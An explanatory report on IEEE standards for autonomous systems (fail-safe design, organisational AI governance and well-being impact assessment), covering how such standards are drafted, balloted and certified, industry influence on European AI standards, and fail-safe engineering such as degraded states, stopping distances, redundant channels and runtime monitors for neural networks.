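# Standards for fail-safe design, organisational governance and well-being impact assessment of autonomous systems

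## What do these standards cover, and what does it mean to follow one?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a driverless car, delivery robot or software agent, that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. A semi-autonomous system shares that choice with a person. Standards bodies have been writing voluntary technical standards for such systems since the mid-2010s. An early one was BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots, which the British Standards Institution introduced in 2016, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Later documents deal with narrower questions. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has published one on how a system should behave when something goes wrong (IEEE 7009-2024, on fail-safe design), one on how an organisation should govern the AI it builds or uses (IEEE 2863-2026,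 on organisational governance) and one on how to assess a system's effects on people's well-being (IEEE 7010-2020). The last four digits of each number give the year of approval.

### Standards and the bodies that publish them

A technical standard is a written set of rules or guidelines for doing something the same way repeatedly. Under the usual definition, which the Croatian standards body HZN publishes on its website, the text must also be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. The definition in a World Trade Organization agreement, quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022), specifies that compliance with a standard "is not mandatory". Rules that people must obey are called technical regulations, and ANSI warns that people often confuse the two.

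The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are national bodies, which develop standards through technical committees. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and the two publish jointly where their fields overlap. IEEE is a public charity that calls itself the world's largest technical professional organisation (IEEE Computer Society, *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee*). Volunteers write its standards under the rules of its standards arm, IEEE SA. UL, which grew out of product-safety testing in the United States, publishes UL 4600 for autonomous products. That standard centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

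CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their standards take the status of national standards, and conflicting national standards must be withdrawn by a set date, according to the stock foreword wording in Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a Norwegian course for people who write standards.

### Shall, should and may

A standard's verbs show which provisions a user must follow. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, "shall" marks a requirement from which a user may not deviate and still conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that one option is particularly suitable but others are allowed. "May" gives permission, and "can" only states that something is possible. The drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2004) explain "should" in almost identical words, so readers can apply the same distinction to standards from either publisher.

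No one has to adopt a voluntary standard, so its mandatory requirements apply only to those who want to claim conformity. If a standard says "the robot shall stop within two metres", a manufacturer whose robot needs three metres cannot claim to conform. If the verb is "should", the same manufacturer can claim conformity, though it would preferably have a reason on file for exceeding the limit.

Only some of a standard's text counts towards conformity. IEEE SA separates normative text, which defines conformance or which a user needs to implement the standard, from informative text, which is there to help. Front matter and notes to tables are informative, but footnotes to tables are normative.

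IEEE bases its grades of document on these verbs. In IEEE SA's classification, a *standard* contains mandatory requirements, a *recommended practice* presents the procedures and positions that IEEE prefers, and a *guide* suggests alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. IEEE can issue any of them as a trial-use document, which stays in effect for at most three years. IEEE PSRC's *"Standards" Word Usage*, a tutorial from one of IEEE's power-engineering committees, explains that the title normally shows the grade by beginning with "Standard for", "Recommended Practice for" or "Guide for".

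By that test, IEEE 7009 is a standard, and IEEE 7010 and IEEE 2863 are recommended practices. IEEE also uses "standard" more broadly, for everything it publishes of this kind. When IEEE SA (2026) announced the approvals of May and June 2026, it listed the recommended practice on governance under "New Standards". The distinction still matters, because a company that skips a mandatory requirement of IEEE 7009 cannot honestly claim to conform to it, whereas IEEE 7010 allows a company to consider a recommendation and decide not to follow it.

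### The three IEEE documents

IEEE 7009 covers how to design autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for failures, such as when sensors get dirty, parts wear out or the software meets a situation its designers did not foresee. A fail-safe system is one whose design ensures that a failure leads to a condition without unacceptable risk of harm. IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a practical, technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and names developers, users and regulators as its audience. Following the standard produces a design. Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote it, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short introduction to the literature behind it. The standard is 45 pages long and free to download. Wallace's group is also writing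 a companion, P7009.1, about intervening when a system already in service behaves anomalously. IEEE authorised that project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026.

IEEE 2863 deals with the organisation rather than the machine. A company can buy or build a sound system without anyone having decided who may deploy it, who reviews it or who can withdraw it. The standard is intended for the governing body, the people who hold final responsibility for an organisation, such as a board of directors. IEEE (2026) describes principles for that body to consider and prioritise, processes for putting them into effect, and case studies that show how to resolve tensions between principles. The output is therefore a way of running the organisation. An earlier IEEE project description gives an idea of the content, listing safety,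 transparency, accountability, responsibility and minimising bias, along with auditing and training. IEEE approved the standard on 4 June 2026, and in August its catalogue still listed it as an "Approved Draft". The wording is mild, recommending only that boards "should consider" the processes.

IEEE 7010 starts from the observation that a system can work as intended, under proper management, and still make people's lives worse. IEEE (2020) presents it as a way to measure the effect of autonomous and intelligent systems on humans, using well-being indices that researchers have already validated. A well-being indicator is a measured quantity, such as reported life satisfaction or air quality, that serves as evidence of how well people's lives are going. The central procedure is the well-being impact assessment, a repeated process of identifying, measuring and acting on a system's effects.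 Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who were members of the group that drafted IEEE 7010, write in *IEEE 7010* that its users include any organisation that designs, deploys, procures or evaluates such systems. The assessment produces a dashboard of indicators, data from before and after people start to use the system, and changes to the system in response. They say IEEE 7010 was made a recommended practice because people still had to learn how AI affects well-being. That seems the right choice, since strict requirements would have locked in methods that nobody had yet tried on a real product.

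### One delivery robot, three sets of questions

If a delivery robot's forward sensor fails halfway across a road, cutting the power would be simple but dangerous, because the robot would be left unlit in a traffic lane. That is not a safe state, which is a condition that the system can enter and hold with an acceptable risk of harm. A better design would use the remaining sensors to move slowly to the far kerb, stop there with the lights flashing and call an operator. Until it reaches the kerb, the robot has to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps performing its function after a failure. In automated driving, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip is called a minimal risk condition.

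Even when the robot stops correctly at the kerb, a cyclist can ride into it. Engineers call the risk that remains after protective measures residual risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In the robot, that would include the circuit that detects the dead sensor and triggers the brakes. A sharp corner at the height of a toddler's head is also a safety problem, but not a functional safety problem. IEEE 7009 covers all of this.

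None of this settles who in the company is accountable for the robot. IEEE 2863 concerns how the board assigns decisions such as letting the robot cross roads, having one operator watch twenty robots, and keeping the fleet running after the second sensor failure of the week, and how it learns what happened. The board's own aims will also conflict. For example, keeping weeks of camera footage helps investigators reconstruct an accident but intrudes on the neighbours' privacy.

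The robot also affects people on its route. A housebound customer gets fresh food, a courier loses shifts, and a man in a wheelchair has less room on the pavement. An assessor following IEEE 7010 would ask such people what they expect and experience, choose indicators to match, and collect figures before the service starts. As Schiff and colleagues describe the method, the assessor would also collect baseline data from a statistically similar population for comparison. The company would then use the results to change the robot or the service, and measure again.

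The same event can look quite different from each of these positions. Suppose the robot always reaches the kerb and stops, as its designers intended, but it stops at the dropped kerb that wheelchair users need to leave the road. The fail-safe mechanism has worked, but in the well-being assessment this counts as a harm, possibly a serious one. Whoever the board has put in charge decides whether to spend money on a different stopping place.

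IEEE did not write the three documents as a set, so a company that wants to use them all has to work out for itself how they fit together. IEEE 7009 and IEEE 7010 both belong to a series on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, though different IEEE societies sponsored them. IEEE 2863 comes from the Computer Society's committee on AI standards. Schiff and colleagues note that nothing else in the ethics series had been published when IEEE 7010 came out, so it does not recommend following any of the others.

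### Who checks the claim?

Suppose the robot's maker prints "conforms to IEEE 7009" in its brochure. How far readers can trust that claim depends on who checked it. Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's shared vocabulary, classifies checkers by their stake in the result.

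When a maker checks its own robot, the assessment is first-party and the resulting statement is called a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the maker hires an outside consultant who works under its control, so a review that a brochure calls "external" may be first-party. A supermarket chain that sends its own engineers to audit the maker before signing a contract carries out a second-party assessment, because it has an interest as a user. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, regulators who act for consumers are also second parties. Certification, which the maker usually pays for, is a statement by a third party, a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the robot.

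Accreditation is a check on the certifier itself. Since the start of 2026, the international authority for accreditation has been Global ACI, which took over from two older organisations. Accreditation is optional, and ISO points out that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO also states that it certifies nobody, so a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" has at best a certificate from another body against an ISO standard. Very often that standard is for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue an objective and correct itself. Such a certificate covers how the company works, not any particular robot.

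The issuing body may keep checking after it grants a certificate, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements are no longer met. This matters more for a robot than for a kettle, because a software update can change the robot after it has been certified.

According to the project description on StandICT.eu, a European site that tracks standards work, IEEE 7009 would provide clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The page is titled *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. IEEE's summary of the finished standard has the same opening and closing sentences but omits the one about the scale. The project description therefore doesn't show buyers that a system following the standard has been scored. Under IEEE's rules, a standard can call for independent assessment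 on grounds of health, safety or the environment, but it cannot specify which certifier to use.

A claim to follow IEEE 7010 or IEEE 2863 is harder still to check, because both standards make recommendations. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, so an auditor has little basis for faulting an organisation that doesn't follow a recommendation. A customer can turn the recommendations into requirements that an auditor can check, such as "the supplier shall carry out the assessment in IEEE 7010 and give us the results every year."

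### When a voluntary standard stops being voluntary

Following any of these documents is voluntary until a law, a contract or a court requires it. ISO (2019) tells people who draft its standards that legislation is mandatory and always comes before a standard. But the law can make use of standards. A city could make conformity with IEEE 7009 a condition of the robot's permit. In the European Union, authorities presume that products meeting certain European standards satisfy the legal requirements those standards cover (a "presumption of conformity"). Contracts can also make standards binding, on a smaller scale, and ISO observes that in some industries certification is already a legal or contractual requirement.

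Courts are less predictable. After an accident, a judge deciding whether the robot's maker took reasonable care may consider what published standards recommended at the time, even if the maker never promised to follow them. Schiff and colleagues argue that following a voluntary standard can show good faith beyond the legal minimum and reduce a company's liability, and that governments sometimes take it into account when awarding contracts and grants. They were arguing for a document they had helped to write, and they acknowledged that there were no case studies of its use at that point. A certificate does not automatically protect its holder either; according to a note in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

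## Who writes these standards, and how?

IEEE 7009 and IEEE 7010 both grew out of IEEE's Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. This volunteer programme produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document that encourages technologists to prioritise ethics when they create such systems. In November 2017 IEEE announced three standards projects inspired by this work, in a press release reproduced in full by Intellectual Property Watch (*New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems*, 2017). They covered fail-safe design, measuring well-being, and "nudging", the open or hidden suggestions by which a robot or program influences people. The initiative's executive director, John Havens, chaired the well-being group. The initiative had more than 250 members then, and IEEE SA (2020) later counted more than 3,000 volunteers.

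### Authorising a project

Work on an IEEE standard, for example one on fail-safe robots, begins when a standards committee submits a project authorisation request. This is usually a standing committee of one of IEEE's technical societies, and it remains responsible for the project until it ends. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, a subcommittee called NesCom reviews the request and the Standards Board decides whether to approve it. The committee then has four years to complete the project. If it needs longer, it must ask for an extension, or IEEE can withdraw the project.

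The form for the fail-safe standard, IEEE SA's *P7009* (2017), records the Board's approval on 15 June 2017. It lists Danit Gal, then a scholar at Peking University, as chair, and gives the expected number of active participants as about 30. The group planned to put a draft to the vote in December 2018 and submit the result for approval in October 2019. The vote opened in November 2023, almost five years late. The authorisation ran only to the end of 2021, so the committee must have obtained at least one extension.

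### Drafting, and the literature behind IEEE 7009

A working group of volunteers writes the text. IEEE organises these groups in two ways. Under the individual method, which the fail-safe project chose for its ballot, people take part on the basis of their own qualifications and experience. Only the officers have to be IEEE SA members, so others can join without paying a membership fee, though a group may charge for meetings to cover its costs. Under the entity method, the members are companies, government agencies or universities. Each must hold an IEEE SA membership, and its representative may act on its instructions.

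All meetings are open to anyone with an interest in the work. Participants must disclose their employer and anyone else who funds their participation, and the minutes list these affiliations next to their names.

The group behind IEEE 7009 also kept a formal list of literature to help it review drafts before the vote. The public version, *7009X Evidence Base* (2024), appeared in August 2024, a month after the standard. Wallace, the group's current chair, sorts its 505 sources with a scheme adapted from medicine:

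| Category | Kind of information | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Syntheses | Systematic | 365 |
| Studies | Empirical | 70 |
| Standards | Reference | 44 |
| Synopses | Summary | 20 |
| Systems | Operational | 6 |

The 70 empirical studies make up only 14% of the list. This small share is less worrying because a single synthesis can draw on dozens of studies.

The total combines the list for IEEE 7009 with a second list for the companion document, P7009.1, and includes some early sources that previous versions had left out. The last version before the vote, from June 2023, had 322 entries. It is probably a better guide than the total to the sources the drafters had, though still incomplete.

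The group searched a larger collection for terms such as "fail-safe", "harm" and "recover" to find candidates, and then reviewed the results. Wallace warns that a source on the list did not necessarily influence the standard. Each entry gives a year, a title, a link and the list and version it belongs to, but not the requirement it supports. A designer who doubts a requirement in IEEE 7009 can therefore see what literature was available, but cannot trace the requirement to its evidence.

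### The ballot

When the draft is ready, IEEE invites people to join a balloting group, which is separate from the working group. Anyone who is a member of IEEE SA or pays a fee for that ballot can join. The invitation stays open for at least 15 days, and the group closes when voting begins. The group should have at least ten members, and no single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of it.

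The first round of voting lasts at least 30 days. IEEE SA sets three conditions for a valid result: at least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions, and at least 75% of the votes that count must be in favour. An objection without a comment does not count towards that last figure.

Suppose a balloting group has 100 members and 80 return a ballot. Twelve abstain, which is 15% of the returned ballots and well within the limit. Of the remaining 68, 50 approve, 15 object with reasons and three object without giving any. The approval rate is 50 out of 65, or 77%, so the draft passes. If those three had each written one relevant comment, the rate would have been 50 out of 68, or 73.5%, and the draft would have failed.

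The working group, or a part of it, must consider every comment, record whether it accepted, revised or rejected the proposed change, and explain any revision or rejection. It must also make a reasonable attempt to satisfy objectors. If it makes substantive changes, or if reasoned objections remain, the draft goes back to the voters in a "recirculation" of at least ten days. Voters see each unresolved objection word for word, with the objector's name and the group's answer, and can change their votes. Once a draft has reached 75% approval, new comments may address only the changed text, anything the changes affect, and the parts still in dispute. This limit prevents a minority from reopening the whole document in every round.

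A 60-day public review starts with the first ballot. During the review, anyone may buy the draft and comment on it, even if they have no vote. The group must reply to these comments too.

IEEE defines consensus as 75% approval after the last required recirculation. The committee should then send the draft on, even if some people still object. Voting on IEEE 7009 ended in March 2024.

### Approval, publication and expiry

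A second subcommittee, RevCom, then examines the file, including the unresolved objections and the answers to them, and the Standards Board votes. Approval requires 75% of the voting members present. The Board's decision confirms that the group followed the procedure and reached consensus, but does not involve a new engineering review. According to IEEE SA guidance (2025), a significant error in handling the ballot may lead to deferral of the document until the committee corrects the error.

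The same division applies to appeals. A person harmed by a standard can appeal to the Board about procedure, but not about a technical decision. The Board does not hear claims based solely on ethical grounds and refers them to IEEE's conduct committees. IEEE also does not interpret its standards, so a designer who is unsure what a sentence in IEEE 7009 requires cannot get an official answer.

The Board approved IEEE 7009 in May 2024, nearly seven years after authorising the project, and IEEE published it in July. According to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*, every IEEE standard has a ten-year life. If nobody completes a revision in that time, the Board considers making the standard inactive at the start of the next calendar year, which would be January 2035 for IEEE 7009. A committee can ask the voters to withdraw a standard sooner, and IEEE encourages reviews whenever new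 information becomes available. Even so, the field changes quickly enough that a standard can remain active well after its examples are out of date.

The well-being project moved faster, and both its focus and the type of document changed. In 2017 IEEE announced it as a "wellbeing metrics standard", and a 105-page draft that IEEE (2019) issued that October was still called a "Draft Standard for Well-being Metrics". By 2 January 2020 it had become a draft recommended practice, a lower grade of document than a standard, for "assessing the impact" of systems on well-being. The new title also shifted the emphasis from the measures to the assessment. IEEE published it as IEEE 7010 in May 2020, two and a half years after the announcement.

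IEEE 2863 took much longer. The Board authorised the project on 13 February 2020 and approved the standard only in June 2026, so this project also outlasted its original four years. Gary Marchant chaired the working group. IEEE's catalogue listed the standard as an "Approved Draft" with no publication date, which suggests that the final edited text was not yet out in August. IEEE published the other two documents roughly two months after approving them.

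### Where countries vote

Individuals vote in IEEE ballots, or organisations do under the entity method, while national bodies vote at ISO and IEC. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC also work through national votes. Individual experts write the drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. A "mirror committee" in each country discusses the draft and settles the national position, which the country's delegation must present. A European standard goes through a public enquiry, open to all interested parties via the national bodies, and then a formal vote. Much of the text comes from international standards. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions from IEC.

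How a small organisation can take part depends on who is writing the standard. A disability charity that wants to change an international standard on delivery robots would normally start by joining its national mirror committee and persuading the other members. If IEEE is writing the standard, the charity can go straight to the working group. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standards work, points out this difference on its page *Ongoing and past projects* for groups deciding where to take part.

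National voting prevents a large country from winning by sending more people, but a multinational company can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then finding out they all had the same line manager.

### Do companies dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) examined JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. It identified 143 apparent members of the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9%, came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the 143.

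The figures are uncertain because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. The researchers relied mainly on LinkedIn, and the European Commission put the real number of experts at more than 200. Some kinds of member probably advertise their role more than others, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect this. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, for example, has more to gain from mentioning the committee than a civil servant does.

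Some national standards bodies publish lists of who sits on the committees that decide how their country votes. These lists are firmer evidence, and they show a similar pattern. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. The only count for ISO itself dates from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3%.

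A committee seat is also of little use to someone who doesn't have time for the work. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. Experts usually pay for their own travel. One non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. The EU recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, but they have no vote in CEN and CENELEC.

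The European Commission defended the system in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. It said strict conflict-of-interest rules, such as those for its own expert groups, would shut out the firms that build AI systems. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

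Neither count settles the question. The result the Commission reported is hard to reconcile with its own statement two months earlier, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry was still in the majority. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply gives neither the response rate nor a definition of "independents", a label some consultants might choose for themselves.

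The Commission says that EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs. The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. The Commission concedes that the groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a lack of specialist skills. It adds that they take an active part, with the small-business organisation leading the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management and quality management.

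It is harder to tell whether the balance of members changes a standard's content. The best evidence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited it at the international level and also edits the corresponding European text. According to an expert who sits on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management requirement. The Commission found the standard unsuitable, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. This need not reflect bad faith, since management standards naturally deal with risk to the organisation. But companies had settled the starting text before most civil society groups could comment on it, and the dispute contributed to delays in the European work.

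The European committee is also more secretive than IEEE. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle and part of the code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting. The same code bars them from revealing who said what, or who a speaker works for, unless they have consent or the official minutes include it. The Ombudsman's inquiry was still under way in May 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

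On paper, IEEE has stronger rules against dominance. If one company's staff dominate a working group, the default remedy is to combine their votes into one. After a standard is approved, IEEE must give a list of the voters, with their affiliations and interest categories, to anyone who asks through the proper channel. The one-third limit is weaker than it sounds because individuals choose their own category, so an engineer at a robot maker might register as a "user".

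Anyone interested can join the fail-safe group, but following its first standard from authorisation to publication took seven years of volunteer work. The finished standard is free through IEEE's GET Program, which also covers other standards from the Global Initiative, so a charity can now read and criticise it. But the charity would have had to buy the draft to read it during the public review, when a comment could still have changed the text.

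## What does it take for an autonomous system to fail safely?

Fail-safe design, the subject of IEEE 7009, depends on catching a problem before it does harm. Engineers distinguish three stages. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make something fail, such as water in the connector of a delivery robot's forward sensor. An error is a wrong value inside the system, such as an outdated reading of "clear for eight metres" that the wet sensor keeps repeating. A failure is a visible departure from what the system should do, such as driving into a bicycle. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) explains that only a fraction of faults become errors, and only a fraction of errors become failures. Designers can reduce either fraction.

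### From fault to safe state

Once the wet sensor starts repeating itself, the robot has to do four things to avoid the bicycle:

1. **Detect the error.** The robot might notice that the reading has stayed the same while its wheels were turning, or that a second sensor disagrees.
2. **Decide what to do.** It could carry on with the second sensor, slow down, head for the kerb or stop where it is.
3. **Make the transition.** Steering, brakes and power all have to work for long enough to carry out the decision.
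4. **Hold the safe state.** The robot stays at the kerb with its brakes on until someone has dealt with the fault.

Designers can easily overlook the last step. If the sensor dries out and starts giving plausible readings again, the robot shouldn't drive off by itself, because the connector still leaks. Some automotive textbooks therefore require a system to stay in its safe state until something outside it, such as a technician's reset, releases it.

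Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and safety concerns what happens when it does. A robot can be safe but unreliable if it stops at the kerb ten times a day, or reliable but unsafe if it runs for a year without trouble and then drives into a crowd. Engineers can measure how often a chip produces faults, but somebody has to judge whether a given consequence counts as a failure and how serious it is. Jenihhin and colleagues observe that standards prescribe categories for this judgement but still leave engineers room to argue for a less critical one. Two companies could therefore assess the same robot by the same standard and get different results.

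### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

The usual terms for a system's response to a fault cause confusion. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many papers on automated driving used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. Papers that did define "fail-operational" disagreed on whether the car keeps working normally after a fault or keeps just enough of its abilities to reach a stopping place.

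Their own definitions depend on whether a fault is present, whether the system is in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well it does so. They write *f* for the combination of faults present. *o*(*f*) is 1 if the system is safe and still provides its function, 0 if it is safe but no longer provides it, and −1 otherwise. They compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ(*f*), with the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system, *p*ₙₒₘ.

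| Term | Condition | Example: a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | No fault, *o* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | The robot makes its round normally |
| Fail-operational | Fault, *o* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A spare sensor takes over and the robot finishes on time |
| Fail-degraded | Fault, *o* = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | The robot finishes its round at half speed |
| Fail-safe | Fault, *o* = 0 | The robot stops at the kerb and waits for collection |
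| Fail-unsafe | Fault, *o* = −1 | The robot stops unlit in a traffic lane |

"Fail-safe" here covers only systems that stop performing their task, which is narrower than its general use. A robot that keeps moving at half speed is fail-degraded under this scheme, although many engineers would call it fail-operational.

Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. A robot may be fail-safe when its forward sensor fails but fail-unsafe when the sensor and the brake controller fail together. With 20 possible faults there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and one that the design doesn't cover invalidates a label for the whole robot. Car makers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which leaves 20 cases to check. A buyer who reads that a robot "is fail-safe" should therefore ask which faults the maker considered.

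The label also depends on which part of the machine it describes. Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system with two motors. If motor A develops a fault and stops exerting force, motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the force the design requires. If B supplies less, but still enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B is too weak to control the car, the steering is fail-unsafe.

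### When switching off is dangerous

How long a system must keep working after a fault depends on how far it is from the nearest acceptable stopping place. For a bench saw, cutting the power is usually a good response. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its flight controls have to keep working until it is on the ground, which may take an hour or more. A car can stop in a road tunnel, but it may be hit from behind, block an ambulance, or leave its passengers in smoke if something catches fire. If the car is a kilometre from the exit and can still drive at 60 km/h, it needs another minute of steering, braking and vision.

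The robotaxi company Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. Its filing to a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024) lists five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car finishes its shift and then goes in for service. In the second, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, a backup system slows it gradually while steering it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, the main driving system has failed completely and the car stops quickly in its lane. Worse faults further limit where the car can stop, so the most serious ones can also leave it in the most dangerous place.

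Planning the stop before anything breaks can preserve some choice about how to stop. In the *Safe Halt* design that Stolte and colleagues describe, the normal driving system continually prepares an emergency path and a maximum speed along it, while a separate detector checks that path for obstacles. If the normal system fails, a selector switches the car to the emergency path, and *Safe Halt* adjusts the speed to avoid collisions. The selector has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, because the car needs it to switch paths. The design still depends on the normal system having planned a good emergency path before it failed.

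It also relies on the end of that path being safe. Stolte and colleagues assume this for their example and say that proving it needs further research. They note that a minimal risk condition "is not necessarily safe". The term describes where the vehicle's safety mechanisms take it. Whether the risk there is acceptable depends on the surroundings, including other road users who have to get past.

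### The conflict with fail-secure design

A fail-secure system locks when something goes wrong, to protect data or property. This often suits an office computer, but a physical system may need to do the opposite, for example by venting pressure or giving a person manual control. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a security measure created a physical danger. In one, building control devices locked operators out during an emergency. In another, electronic door latches on Tesla cars failed during battery fires and trapped people inside. The paper cites 15 deaths linked to being unable to get out. It takes these cases from other publications and summarises them too briefly to show how much the security measure contributed to each.

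A door can often be both safe and secure if it stays locked from the outside and has a mechanical handle on the inside. This is harder to achieve for a delivery robot that takes remote commands. If the robot accepts only authenticated commands, nobody can stop it remotely when the authentication server goes down. But a prankster could strand the whole fleet if the robots accepted a stop command from anyone. A reasonable compromise is to require strong authentication for starting and steering, and to put a physical stop button on each robot, so that a prankster has to stop them one at a time.

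Jablonski and colleagues argue that American policy makes the conflict worse. They examined 292 policy documents and found 46 obligations for physical systems to withstand attacks or other disruption. Of these, 28 pointed to general IT security frameworks, which don't require an analysis of physical hazards. Only 12 pointed to engineering standards that do more to address physical consequences. The researchers did the coding themselves, and their collection leans towards defence.

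Security measures can also cause delays. According to the same paper, setting up an encrypted connection can take longer than the tenth of a second that some control systems allow. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

### How far a vehicle travels before it stops

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.89 metres per second, when an obstacle appears. It needs 0.4 seconds to detect the obstacle, decide to stop and apply the brakes. During that time it travels:

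13.89 × 0.4 = 5.56 m

The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 6 m/s², that is:

13.89² ÷ (2 × 6) = 16.08 m

The total is 21.6 metres. Rounding the two distances to 5.6 and 16.1 before adding them gives 21.7. The stop takes about 2.7 seconds from start to finish.

Small design choices can use up a lot of this distance. If the software checks a sensor's health only every half-second, the vehicle may travel up to 6.9 metres before an error is noticed. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 32.2 metres.

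The calculation also shows why slowing down is a useful response to a fault. If a dirty lens reduces the car's reliable sensing range to 15 metres, the car can no longer stop within that range at 50 km/h. At 40 km/h it needs 14.7 metres to stop, so it can continue, but with a margin of only 0.3 metres.

### What a second channel is worth

The transition to a safe state needs working equipment, so designers often duplicate the critical parts. Suppose a robot has two separate channels, each running from a sensor to the brakes, and either can stop it. Each has a 10⁻⁴ chance, or one in 10,000, of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is:

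10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Real channels often share a power supply, a software library or a puddle. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then:

0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶

The remaining independent failures add only about 9 × 10⁻⁹, a negligible amount. The result is about 500 times the first figure. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day would have one double failure every 20 days instead of one every 27 years.

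A third channel of the same kind would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too. Making the channels different is usually better, for example by pairing a camera with radar and giving each its own power supply.

Both figures also hold only if someone notices when the first channel fails. If the robot tests its channels only once every 100 hours, each has roughly a 1% chance of failing between tests. The chance of losing both in that period is about 10⁻⁴, an average of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 100 times the original figure even without common-cause failures.

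### Why learned components are harder

A broken wire or a frozen sensor usually leaves a trace that a designer can check for, but a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians can mistake one for a statue even when every chip and line of code works as intended. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use the term "silent failure" for a confident but wrong output with no crash or error code. Running a second copy of the network doesn't help, because it will make the same mistake on the same image.

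Testing cannot rule out such mistakes either, because nobody can try every combination of street, weather and clothing. An alternative is a runtime monitor, a small separate program that checks the network's behaviour against fixed rules while the system runs. These checks don't depend on how the network works. If the network breaks a rule, the monitor triggers a prepared response, such as slowing down, switching to a simpler controller or stopping.

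The rules have to be precise enough for a program to check. "Detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague. Yang and Wang write their rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values should change over time. One of their examples is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated interval". In words, whenever an object is less than 30 metres away and the network has labelled it a pedestrian, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second.

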